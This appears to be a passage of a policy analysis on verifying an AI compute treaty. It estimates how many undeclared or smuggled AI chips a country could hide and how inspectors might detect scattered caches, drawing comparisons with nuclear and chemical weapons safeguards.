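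A calculation shows why combining the accounts helps. At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the measured amount never quite matches the books. Assume that the typical error (the standard deviation) at each of the eight plants is 1 kg. A loss of 1 kg at one plant looks like an ordinary error, since a shortfall at least that large would occur by chance 16% of the time. The eight losses add up to 8 kg. But if the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. The error in the total is

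√8 × 1 kg ≈ 2.8 kg

The missing 8 kg is 2.8 times the typical error, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. That is good grounds for an investigation, even though the loss was undetectable at any single plant.

The method fails if the plants share an error. If all eight used a scale with the same fault, their errors would add up to 8 kg instead of cancelling out, and the combined loss would look no more suspicious than the individual ones. Large plants are also a problem, because a significant quantity is a fixed amount while measurement errors grow with the amount of material. A plant that handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an error of 0.5% would have an uncertainty of 40 kg, enough for five bombs.

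A state can also stay below the threshold by removing small amounts repeatedly until they add up to a significant quantity within one accounting period. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion. Adding up losses over time can reveal it, just as adding up losses across sites can reveal the eight-plant scheme. The IAEA keeps its detailed targets in internal documents, so outsiders cannot tell how large a scattered loss would have to be before inspectors pursued it.

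### A nuclear-style cap on exempt chips

The earlier calculation put a "significant quantity" of chips at 64 H100-equivalents, enough to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year at one site. The draft's site threshold is 16, a quarter of a significant quantity. Paragraph 37 allows a whole country to exempt only an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium. The table applies this one-eighth limit to chips, for three possible definitions of a dangerous training run.

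| Dangerous amount of training (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed for a year | Cap on a country's exempt chips at one-eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 64 | 8 |
| 10²⁵ | 640 | 80 |
| 10²⁶ | 6,400 | 800 |

A national cap of 8 chips would be far too low, since a single university server could use it up. Even 800 is probably too low for a large country. A national tolerance of 10,000 chips would be as strict as the rule for plutonium only if the dangerous amount of training were about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the largest run on record in mid-2026.

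Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, by contrast, a tolerance of 10,000 undeclared chips would let a country carry out dozens of prohibited training runs a year, even if the chips were spread over small sites.

The nuclear cap can be so tight because hardly anyone needs a small private stock of plutonium, but thousands of laboratories and companies have good reasons to own a few AI chips. So a chip treaty cannot have a low training ceiling, a generous exemption for small owners and the safety margin of nuclear safeguards all at once.

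Requiring small owners to report their chips but not to admit inspectors would ease this conflict. In the earlier example, where a country's records and declarations differ by 50,000 H100-equivalents, reports of 45,000 from small owners would leave only 5,000 unexplained. The treaty could then set a larger limit for exempt chips that owners have reported and a smaller one for chips that nobody has explained. The reported chips would still carry some risk, but the other parties would know how many there were.

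### Chips that owners can reuse, count and link

Chemical thresholds are mostly based on a plant's activity over a year, which makes sense for materials that factories use up. A site that only stores a Schedule 2 chemical does not trigger a plant declaration, however much it holds. The same rule for chips would miss a warehouse full of new servers. Training also doesn't use up an H100, so the same 64 chips could do a prohibited run every year until they broke down.

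The Convention has a rule for chemicals that a plant recovers and reuses. In a continuous process, the operator adds the amount in the equipment to the amount needed during the year to replace losses. With 60 kg in circulation and 50 kg of replacements, the total is 110 kg, and a plant with a 100 kg threshold must declare it. The operator counts the 60 kg only once, however many times it circulates. A count of chips should likewise cover the hardware in existence, adding replacements only if the old chips still work. The limit on how much Schedule 1 material a country holds at any time is therefore a better model for chips than the limit on how much it acquires in a year.

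Chips are easier to count than powders and liquids because each one has an identifier. A declared data centre is therefore more like a store of sealed fuel rods than a plutonium plant. If one chip were missing from each of 64 data centres, inspectors with complete registers could find every gap without statistical estimates, so declared sites need almost no tolerance for measurement error. Inspectors would still have to check that the hardware works, because a cheat could leave dummy circuit boards in the racks, just as a state could replace nuclear fuel with dummy rods.

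Exact counting does not help with chips that were never registered. Estimates of their number depend on sales figures and assumed prices, and a wrong price shifts every country's estimate in the same direction. Adding up more countries or sites would not cancel that error, just as weighing plutonium at eight plants with the same faulty scale would not cancel the scale's error.

The largest difference between chips and nuclear material is how quickly separate holdings become dangerous. A state that had taken plutonium from eight facilities would have to bring it together and shape it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, which gives inspectors at least some chance to notice the work. Chips in separate caches can start training together as soon as their software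 connects, without being moved.

This also weakens the argument that the dispersal penalty justifies giving scattered chips a lower weight, as paragraph 37 gives low-enriched uranium. Counting every chip at full weight is safer, because an owner can load a few dozen servers into lorries and have them running in one hall within days, whereas raising the enrichment of uranium requires a specialised plant.

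A national ceiling also does not address links between countries. Under the Convention, a state must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before it sends Schedule 1 chemicals to another state, except for tiny medical samples of one toxin, so two countries cannot lawfully pool their stocks in secret. But five allied countries, each with a cache of 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, could train one model together without moving any hardware across a border. Each country would be within its tolerance, even though together they would have 50,000 undeclared H100-equivalents.

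Nuclear safeguards cover material used in activities within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". A chip treaty could similarly count chips abroad towards the total of whichever government controls them. It could also forbid governments from linking undeclared chips across borders, although inspectors would have the same difficulty proving a link as they would within one country.

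A ceiling like the one on Schedule 1 chemicals would make each country legally responsible for the sum of all its small holdings, which the MIRI draft does not do. But the chemical ceiling works with little information about the smallest laboratories because they can make so little. The smallest chip owners could together hold most of a country's undeclared chips, so the other parties would need their own estimate of the undeclared total.

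## How a country's undeclared total could be estimated

Nobody can count undeclared chips directly. Foreign inspectors would have to infer the total from records that chips leave elsewhere, such as in a factory's order book or a customs file. The method is the one that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium: add up what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the remainder with the declarations. For chips, the balance is:

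undeclared total = made at home + lawful imports + smuggled imports − exports − retired chips − declared chips

Each term is in H100-equivalents and covers every year since the first AI chips went on sale. If small owners report their exempt chips, subtracting those too gives the unaccounted total.

Exports have to include chips that leave a country illegally. A server smuggled from Malaysia to China counts as a Malaysian export and a Chinese import, so leaving it out makes the estimate of Malaysia's total too high and the estimate of China's too low by the same amount. The two errors cancel in the world total. Inspectors who knew how many chips factories had made and how many had worn out could therefore check the sum of all countries' declarations without knowing anything about smuggling, but they couldn't tell which country had the missing chips.

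### Where the figures come from

Production is the best-documented term. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so its records cover most of the world's output. They show how many dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) each customer ordered, but not who is behind the customer. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei bought over two million advanced dies through shell companies. TSMC recorded every die, but under the shell companies' names. If each die went into one Ascend 910B, which counts as about a third of an H100, together they would equal about 650,000 H100s.

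Companies that make high-bandwidth memory can provide a separate check. An H100 contains five stacks of this memory. If a company reports making 200,000 similar chips but has bought 1.5 million stacks, it has enough memory for another 100,000 chips. Stockpiling weakens this check. American plans to restrict sales of the memory leaked almost six months before the restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to buy a year's supply. Treaty negotiations would probably give companies even more time to stockpile.

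Outsiders have mostly estimates of how many AI chips Chinese factories produce. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a forecast that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or very roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes Huawei overtaking Nvidia as China's main source of AI chips. This shift makes the uncertainty about Huawei's production matter more.

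Sales records identify the first buyer, who may resell the chips. American rules require exporters to trace the end user, but enforcement is still patchy for the resellers and distributors in between, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit trade.

Customs offices record the value of a shipment, and analysts have to estimate the number of chips from it. The mismatch between China's and Malaysia's records of server trade, mentioned earlier, is $3.2 billion. In the smuggling cases that Epoch AI has collected, servers with H100s cost about $25,000 per H100-equivalent, while a mixture that was half newer B200s cost about $18,000. The $3.2 billion could therefore have bought 128,000 H100-equivalents at the higher price or 180,000 at the lower one.

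Analysts also make ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its figures on who owns the world's AI chips had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

The worst records are probably those of chips that have stopped working. Under the MIRI draft, a chip counts until officials certify its destruction. This rule stops owners from falsely claiming to have scrapped chips, but it also means that any chip thrown away without certification stays in the undeclared total. If owners in a country with 2 million H100-equivalents had discarded 2% of them without reporting it, the balance would include 40,000 undeclared H100-equivalents that no longer exist.

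### A country with 2 million H100-equivalents

The table shows a balance for an imaginary country. The error is the typical size of a mistake (one standard deviation), and the percentages are assumed.

| Term | Main source | H100-equivalents | Assumed error | Error in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made at home | Foundries, memory makers | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| Lawful imports | Sales records, customs | 1,700,000 | 2% | 34,000 |
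| Smuggled imports | Court cases, journalists, intelligence | 50,000 | 50% | 25,000 |
| Exports | Customs, foreign registers | −50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Retired chips | Owners, scrap dealers | −100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| Stock in the country | | 2,000,000 | | |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, as they did for the eight plutonium plants:

√(40,000² + 34,000² + 25,000² + 5,000² + 20,000²) ≈ 62,000

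That is about 3% of the stock. If the errors have a common cause and all push the result the same way, they add up to 124,000, or 6%.

The largest errors account for most of the combined error, so perfect export records would barely reduce it. Inspectors in the factories and full access to lawful sellers' books could remove the two largest errors. An error of about 32,000 would remain, nearly all of it from smuggling and scrap.

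Suppose the government declares 1,960,000 H100-equivalents. The balance leaves 40,000 undeclared, with an error of about 60,000, so the true figure could easily be zero or 100,000.

The next table shows what this means for a national tolerance if the other parties raise an alarm whenever the estimate exceeds the tolerance. It leaves out exempt chips. A false alarm is one raised when a country has no undeclared chips. The "reliably caught" columns give the smallest undeclared total that would set off the alarm 95% of the time.

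| National tolerance | False alarm (3% error) | Reliably caught (3% error) | False alarm (0.3% error) | Reliably caught (0.3% error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 43% | 110,000 | 5% | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 20% | 150,000 | Under 0.1% | 60,000 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 200,000 | Under 0.1% | 110,000 |
| 200,000 | Under 0.1% | 300,000 | Under 0.1% | 210,000 |

With a 3% error in the estimate, the parties could not enforce a tolerance much below 100,000 H100-equivalents without often accusing innocent countries. A country that hid that many would still have an even chance of escaping notice. In a year at one site, those chips could do 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training, about three times the largest run on record in mid-2026.

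A tolerance of 10,000 would require an error of about 0.3%. A tolerance of 64, the number that could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling in a year, would require an error of 0.002%, or about 40 H100-equivalents in 2 million, which is far smaller than any balance based on trade records will achieve.

Repeating the estimate each year would not help much, because it would mostly reuse the same records. A country that came under suspicion because of a wrong import figure in 2024 would still be under suspicion in 2030. However, an alarm only starts an inquiry, so the parties could accept more false alarms if a suspected government could clear itself quickly, for example by opening its scrap records.

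### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China

The example assumed that analysts know the smuggled total to within about 50%, but they know China's much less precisely. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025. The median was 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power. The study excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent, a practice that is generally legal.

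The evidence comes from American indictments and journalists. Epoch AI sorted it into evidence of diversion, when chips leave lawful trade, and evidence of resale, when they are sold inside China. Diversion happens, for example, when a front company orders servers and sends them on to China. A smuggled chip normally goes through both steps, so estimates based on each should roughly agree.

Epoch AI listed twelve alleged cases of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, totalling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They range from a case involving a student with six chips to one in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth. The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90% of the total.

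The list includes allegations that may be false and omits smuggling that nobody noticed, so Epoch AI adjusted for both. It assumed that reports are about 80% accurate and gave the largest cases separate ranges, because some of the chips involved may never have reached China. It then divided the adjusted total by the share of smuggling that is detected, using a median of 25%. It based this share partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades, since catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments.

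A rough version of the calculation takes the middle of Epoch AI's range for Supermicro (three-quarters of the alleged amount), half the amount for Megaspeed, and all of the rest:

(0.75 × 141,000) + (0.5 × 111,000) + 30,000 ≈ 191,000

191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the rough version gives nearly the same range, from 190,000 at 80% detection to 1.5 million at 10%. So almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note.

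The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when journalists reported less about their number. Each seller might handle between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI allowed for larger volumes between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. One reseller reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. Epoch AI then raised the result because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without going through a visible seller. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

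Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated values, with more weight on diversion. Because both distributions have a long upper tail, averaging raised the median to 660,000. It also narrowed the range, which is justified only if the two estimates are independent, and they partly overlap. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the chips that journalists found on sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

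Other estimates are similar, but they rely partly on the same model, so their agreement is weaker support than three separate studies would be. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS (2025) calls this data patchy and likely unreliable. The CNAS model gave a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that model to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's resale method also follows it closely.

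ChinaTalk estimates that 378,000 chips were smuggled and Epoch AI estimates 466,000, a gap of 23%. The gap widens to 47% in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models.

### What that range means for a tolerance today

Suppose a treaty took effect now and the other parties used Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for chips smuggled into China. If the true number were 290,000 and China declared them all, the balance would wrongly show 370,000 missing. If the true number were 1.6 million and China declared 660,000, the balance would show none missing while 940,000 stayed hidden. Those 940,000, if placed at one site, could do about thirty times as much training in a year as the largest run on record in mid-2026.

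A tolerance of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips would therefore be unenforceable by this method. Governments may know more than the public does, and ChinaTalk hopes that the American government secretly has a credible estimate of China's computing power. But an estimate that a government cannot show to anyone is a poor basis for accusing another country.

Declarations made under the treaty could provide better evidence. According to Epoch AI, selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, so buyers there could declare them without admitting to a crime under Chinese law. They might still fear that foreign inspectors would use the declarations to trace and punish their suppliers. An amnesty for past smuggling would make honest declarations more likely, but it would also let some smugglers go free.

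### Plan A's target of 98.5%

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about finding chips. In July 2026, it published the full version of Plan A, its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. Its *AI 2040* announcement presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the material, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team expects governments to track down 98.5% of existing chips.

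The argument is that most AI chips are hard to hide because they are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two countries would also take joint control of new supply, which comes from only a few designers and factories. They would then move nearly all chips into licensed data centres that each country could audit.

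The remaining 1.5% is about 300,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate that about 20 million had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That estimate is already a year old, and Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. If the total has grown 2.5-fold in a year, as quarterly sales have, it is now around 50 million, and 1.5% of it is 750,000, enough to fill almost 47,000 caches of 16.

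The plan's own estimate of a secret project is larger still. A reader quotes it in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the team. If China competently diverted chips starting a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be at most 1.4% of the total only if the world had at least 107 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, which the scenario sets in 2029. A reply in the discussion adds that the 1.5 million does not account for the chance that the United States later detects the project.

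The amount that could stay hidden in China also depends on whether the 1.5% is a share of the world's chips or of China's. Alexander writes first that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and then that the United States could be confident of at least 98.5% of China's. The estimate quoted from the plan is a share of the world's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, some of them abroad, or about 14% of a world total of 20 million. If China hid 280,000 of these and inspectors found everything else, they would have found 98.6% of the world's computing power but only 90% of China's.

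Present-day smuggling is another reason for doubt. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is almost 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025. To reach the target, governments would have to find most of the smuggled chips where they are now, regardless of what is in the original sales records. That is plausible for chips in large data centres, but less so for those that Chinese resellers sold a few dozen at a time.

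The plan can work even if some chips remain unaccounted for. According to Alexander, the team calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would take more than a decade to reach an explosive rate of AI progress, and the team aims to have solved the main safety problems by about then. But he warns that better chips and algorithms could eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on the sort of hardware universities own. After that, no tracking target would be high enough. The team says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal.

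### A register for new chips

Plan A would make chip factories, their customers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay on the plan's chip rules, compares the system with American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which cover the factory, the pharmacy and the sale to the patient. He notes that in January 2026 the American government introduced identity checks on buyers and their customers as part of its terms for selling certain chips to China.

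Under such a register, every new chip would have a serial number and a known owner from the day it left the factory. Inspectors would no longer have to divide revenue by a guessed price. When a chip crossed a border, the two countries' entries would have to match. Some errors would remain, for example if an owner reported a stolen or hidden chip as broken.

Location checks could help keep the register accurate. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. A quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not switched on. Inspectors would still have to visit or use cameras when something looked wrong.

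A register does not cover chips sold before it began. The table follows the imaginary country with 2 million H100-equivalents and a 3% error. It assumes the stock doubles every year and the register has a 0.1% error for new chips.

| Years since the register began | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Error without a register | Error with a register | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3% |
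| 1 | 4 million | 120,000 | 60,000 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 8 million | 240,000 | 60,000 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 16 million | 480,000 | 62,000 | 0.4% |

After three years, the error is almost 90% smaller than it would be without the register. It looks very small as a share of the stock, but slightly more H100-equivalents are in doubt than on the first day, so it matters whether a treaty states its tolerance as a percentage or as a number. Starting the register before the treaty would help more than refining it afterwards, because every month of delay adds more unrecorded chips.

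### What MIRI proposes for chips already sold

Scher and colleagues devote an appendix of their draft to the existing stock. Each government would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, and the other parties would have to satisfy themselves that it had not overlooked or concealed any. The work would start with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring |
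|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 |
| Day 100 | Over 100 |
| Year 2 | Over 16 |

The timetable starts with large clusters because they could reach the training limits soonest and are the easiest to find. It does not cover single chips. A few facilities hold most of the world's AI chips, so governments would register most of the chips long before they registered most of the clusters.

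Owners would have to report their clusters, and governments would compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues expect even secret government projects to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They suggest that when other countries carry out checks, inspectors might examine only samples of the sales data, to protect business secrets. Samples could expose a false record, but they would not give inspectors the complete import figure that a national balance needs.

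Sales records are less useful for small clusters, so the appendix adds incentives for owners. A government could buy their chips, or let them retain ownership and use the chips remotely while they are housed in a monitored facility, perhaps with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction. This would remove chips that someone might repair. It would also improve the balance by showing officials how quickly chips fail, which owners now have little reason to record.

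To find chips whose owners do not come forward, Scher and colleagues propose undercover operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers, and close monitoring of repair shops and the black market. They estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, a range even wider than Epoch AI's. Manufacturers could also add location tracking to the software updates that fix security flaws, but owners could refuse the updates, and Scher and colleagues do not expect tracking on today's chips to withstand a determined state. The appendix also covers searches for individual sites, such as by satellite.

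These measures would turn undeclared chips into declared ones, but the draft does not say how anyone would know when to stop. A balance, which compares records with declarations, could help. If the gap between the two shrank from 200,000 chips to 50,000 over the two years and then stayed there, the remainder would be some mixture of exempt chips, bad records and hidden clusters, and further searches would need more specific evidence than the total.

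Waiting for the missing chips to wear out would not solve the problem either. If a tenth of them failed each year, about 35,000 of 60,000 H100-equivalents would still work after five years. Even if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the slow rate Rahman assumes under a treaty, each remaining chip would then be as useful for training as more than seven are today. The smaller stock would therefore be about four and a half times as useful for training as the original 60,000 are now.

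## Finding small caches, and what one discovery proves

A national balance can suggest that chips are missing, but it can't show where they are. To find them, inspectors have to search for buildings, equipment or people. A small cache is harder to find than a large data centre, but if an owner has hundreds of caches, inspectors have hundreds of chances to find one. What a discovery proves depends on whether the treaty limits each site or the country's total.

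### How size affects the chance of detection

The table combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues with physical details from Koopmanschap and Barten. It assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and 2025 prices.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Price of the chips | How easy to find | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $2.5–3.1 billion | Easy | Very large buildings, substations, transmission lines |
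| 10,000 | 10 MW | $250–310 million | Probably easy | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $25–31 million | Uncertain | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kW | $2.5–3.1 million | Difficult below this size | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 16 kW | $400,000–500,000 | Likely to be challenging | None |

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so cooling equipment often reveals a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, but it may have a row of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses a type of cooling unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

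In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images recognised every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This was a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A load of about 100 kilowatts could also be a cold store or a telephone exchange. Scher and colleagues do not rely on satellites to find clusters of 100 chips or fewer, or on power monitoring to find clusters of 1,000 or fewer.

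Even searches for data centres concentrate on sites far larger than a cache. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many "smaller" data centres, meaning those under 100 megawatts, go unreported and could add up to a lot of computing power. A 100-megawatt site uses over 6,000 times the power of a cache of 16 chips.

All these judgements apply only to owners who aren't trying to hide. If a government deliberately conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape notice.

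### More caches, more chances of exposure

Suppose each cache has the same chance *p* of exposure in a year, and that the exposure of one cache doesn't affect the others. The chance that all *n* caches stay hidden is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is exposed is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 caches has a 1% chance of being found, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Nobody has measured *p*, the chance of finding any given cache, so the table also gives results for a chance ten times smaller.

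| Caches of 16 | H100-equivalents | At least one exposed in a year, p = 1% | At least one exposed in a year, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 160 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 8,000 | 99% | 39% |

Splitting up a large data centre can therefore make discovery more likely. Suppose a single hall with 8,000 H100-equivalents has an 80% chance of exposure in a year. If its owner divides the chips among 500 caches, inspectors have a more than 80% chance of finding at least one whenever *p* is above about 0.3%.

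But finding the hall reveals all 8,000 H100-equivalents, while finding one cache reveals 16. At p = 1%, inspectors would expect to find five of the 500 caches in a year, and the other 495 could continue training without them.

The first row of the table matters most for the MIRI draft. Four caches of 16 could reach its training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in roughly half a year to a year, depending on the number format and how much efficiency is lost by spreading the work across sites. Even at p = 1%, a project that small would have a 96% chance of going unnoticed for a year. A run just above the ceiling is therefore an exception to MIRI's argument that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and could not keep them all hidden. The argument may still hold for an attempt to match the largest models.

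### When a state protects all its caches

The formula assumes that caches are exposed independently. This is plausible for unrelated owners, each of whom might be exposed by a suspicious landlord or a talkative employee. The assumption fails when one government runs all the caches, because the same police force, security service and courts protect every site. If a local inspector reports a strange server room at any of the 500 sites, an official in the capital can close the case.

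To see how much this matters, suppose the state's protection holds completely in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, perhaps because a senior official defects, each cache has a 10% chance of exposure. Each cache's average chance is still 1% a year, but the results for the whole network are very different:

| Caches | At least one exposed in a year, independent | At least one exposed in a year, shared protection |
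|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 10% |

If the caches share the same protection, adding more beyond the first few dozen hardly raises the chance of exposure, which cannot exceed the 10% chance that the protection fails. But if the protection fails, inspectors would find about 50 of the 500 caches rather than five.

Rahman notes that an inspection of one site can produce evidence that exposes the whole operation, since sites under shared management may have a common buyer, technician or computer that coordinates training. Because training can continue after the loss of a few sites, Rahman recommends that inspectors visit the suspected sites at the same time.

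### Tools that suit many small sites

Satellites are used to find large buildings, so finding small caches has to rely more on people, purchases and the chips themselves. Rahman rated several measures, based on judgement, by how well they would work against private groups and against states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
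|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Whistleblowers are useful against a scattered project because it needs many staff. The formula for sites also applies to people. If 100 employees each have a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With three trusted employees, it is 3%. One technician may also know about dozens of sites, so a single report can reveal far more than a single search.

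A U.S. programme pays people who report financial crime 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create a similar incentive programme for people who report illegal chip exports, and would protect them. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026).

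Recent studies disagree about whether whistleblowers would help against states. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for international verification at every cluster size, while Rahman rates them low because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another. The MIRI draft tries to solve this by requiring governments to offer informants and their families asylum and safe travel, but it does not require rewards, because some people might see those as paying citizens to betray their country. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well such programmes would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A government can choose loyal people and threaten their relatives, so Rahman's low rating seems more realistic for a small state project.

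Purchase records work best against private groups. The chips for 500 caches would cost $200–250 million, and a company in a market economy would find it hard to spend that much without leaving invoices and bank transfers. These records can identify the chips' owner, but not necessarily their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* nevertheless recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites work as a single data centre.

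Location checks could supply the missing address. A register of each chip's location would show 16 chips in each of 500 rented rooms as clearly as 8,000 in one hall, provided the rule covers exempt chips too. A video tour is a cheaper way to follow up an odd result than a visit, but IAPS warns that an owner could stage the scene or generate a false picture with AI.

Most chips already in use do not support location checks, and someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. If thousands of chips stopped responding at once, that would be a warning sign, but chips also stop responding when they break. If 2% of a country's 2 million chips broke in a year, the 8,000 chips in 500 caches would be hard to distinguish from the 40,000 broken ones unless owners had to hand in broken chips.

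In early December 2026, American lawmakers were considering whether to require location trackers on some chips, possibly through the annual defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Under the MIRI draft, a country must admit them within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and it can receive at most 20 such visits a year. Rahman cites as a precedent the nuclear inspections that the United States and Russia carried out on each other, up to 18 a year. But those inspectors mostly visited bases that the other side had declared, which is much easier than finding a rented room.

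Twenty visits would achieve little without good tips. If 1,000 caches were hidden among 100,000 similar business premises, 20 random visits would have an 18% chance of finding at least one. Among a million premises, the chance would be 2%. MIRI's blog post mentions random inspections, but the draft treaty allows challenge inspections only when they are based on credible information.

A more serious weakness of the draft is that its Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. A refusal would still look suspicious, but it would not show what is in the building.

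*The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for traffic patterns typical of distributed training, or that governments could assign the search to intelligence agencies. It concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the traffic checks, and Rahman expects them to fail against private groups as well as states. Intelligence agencies can combine intercepted messages, informants and financial records, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they got their information.

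### What a found cache proves

Suppose inspectors follow a tip to a rented room and find 16 working H100s that appear in no declaration. A cluster of this size is exempt under the MIRI draft, so to show a breach the inspectors would have to establish at least one of the following:

- The cache exceeds the limit on computing capacity or memory after all, for example because there are more chips in the next room.
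- The chips worked jointly with chips at other sites, and together they exceed the limit.
- The owner moved the chips between sites to defeat monitoring, or split up a larger cluster to avoid declaring it.
- The chips carried out prohibited training.

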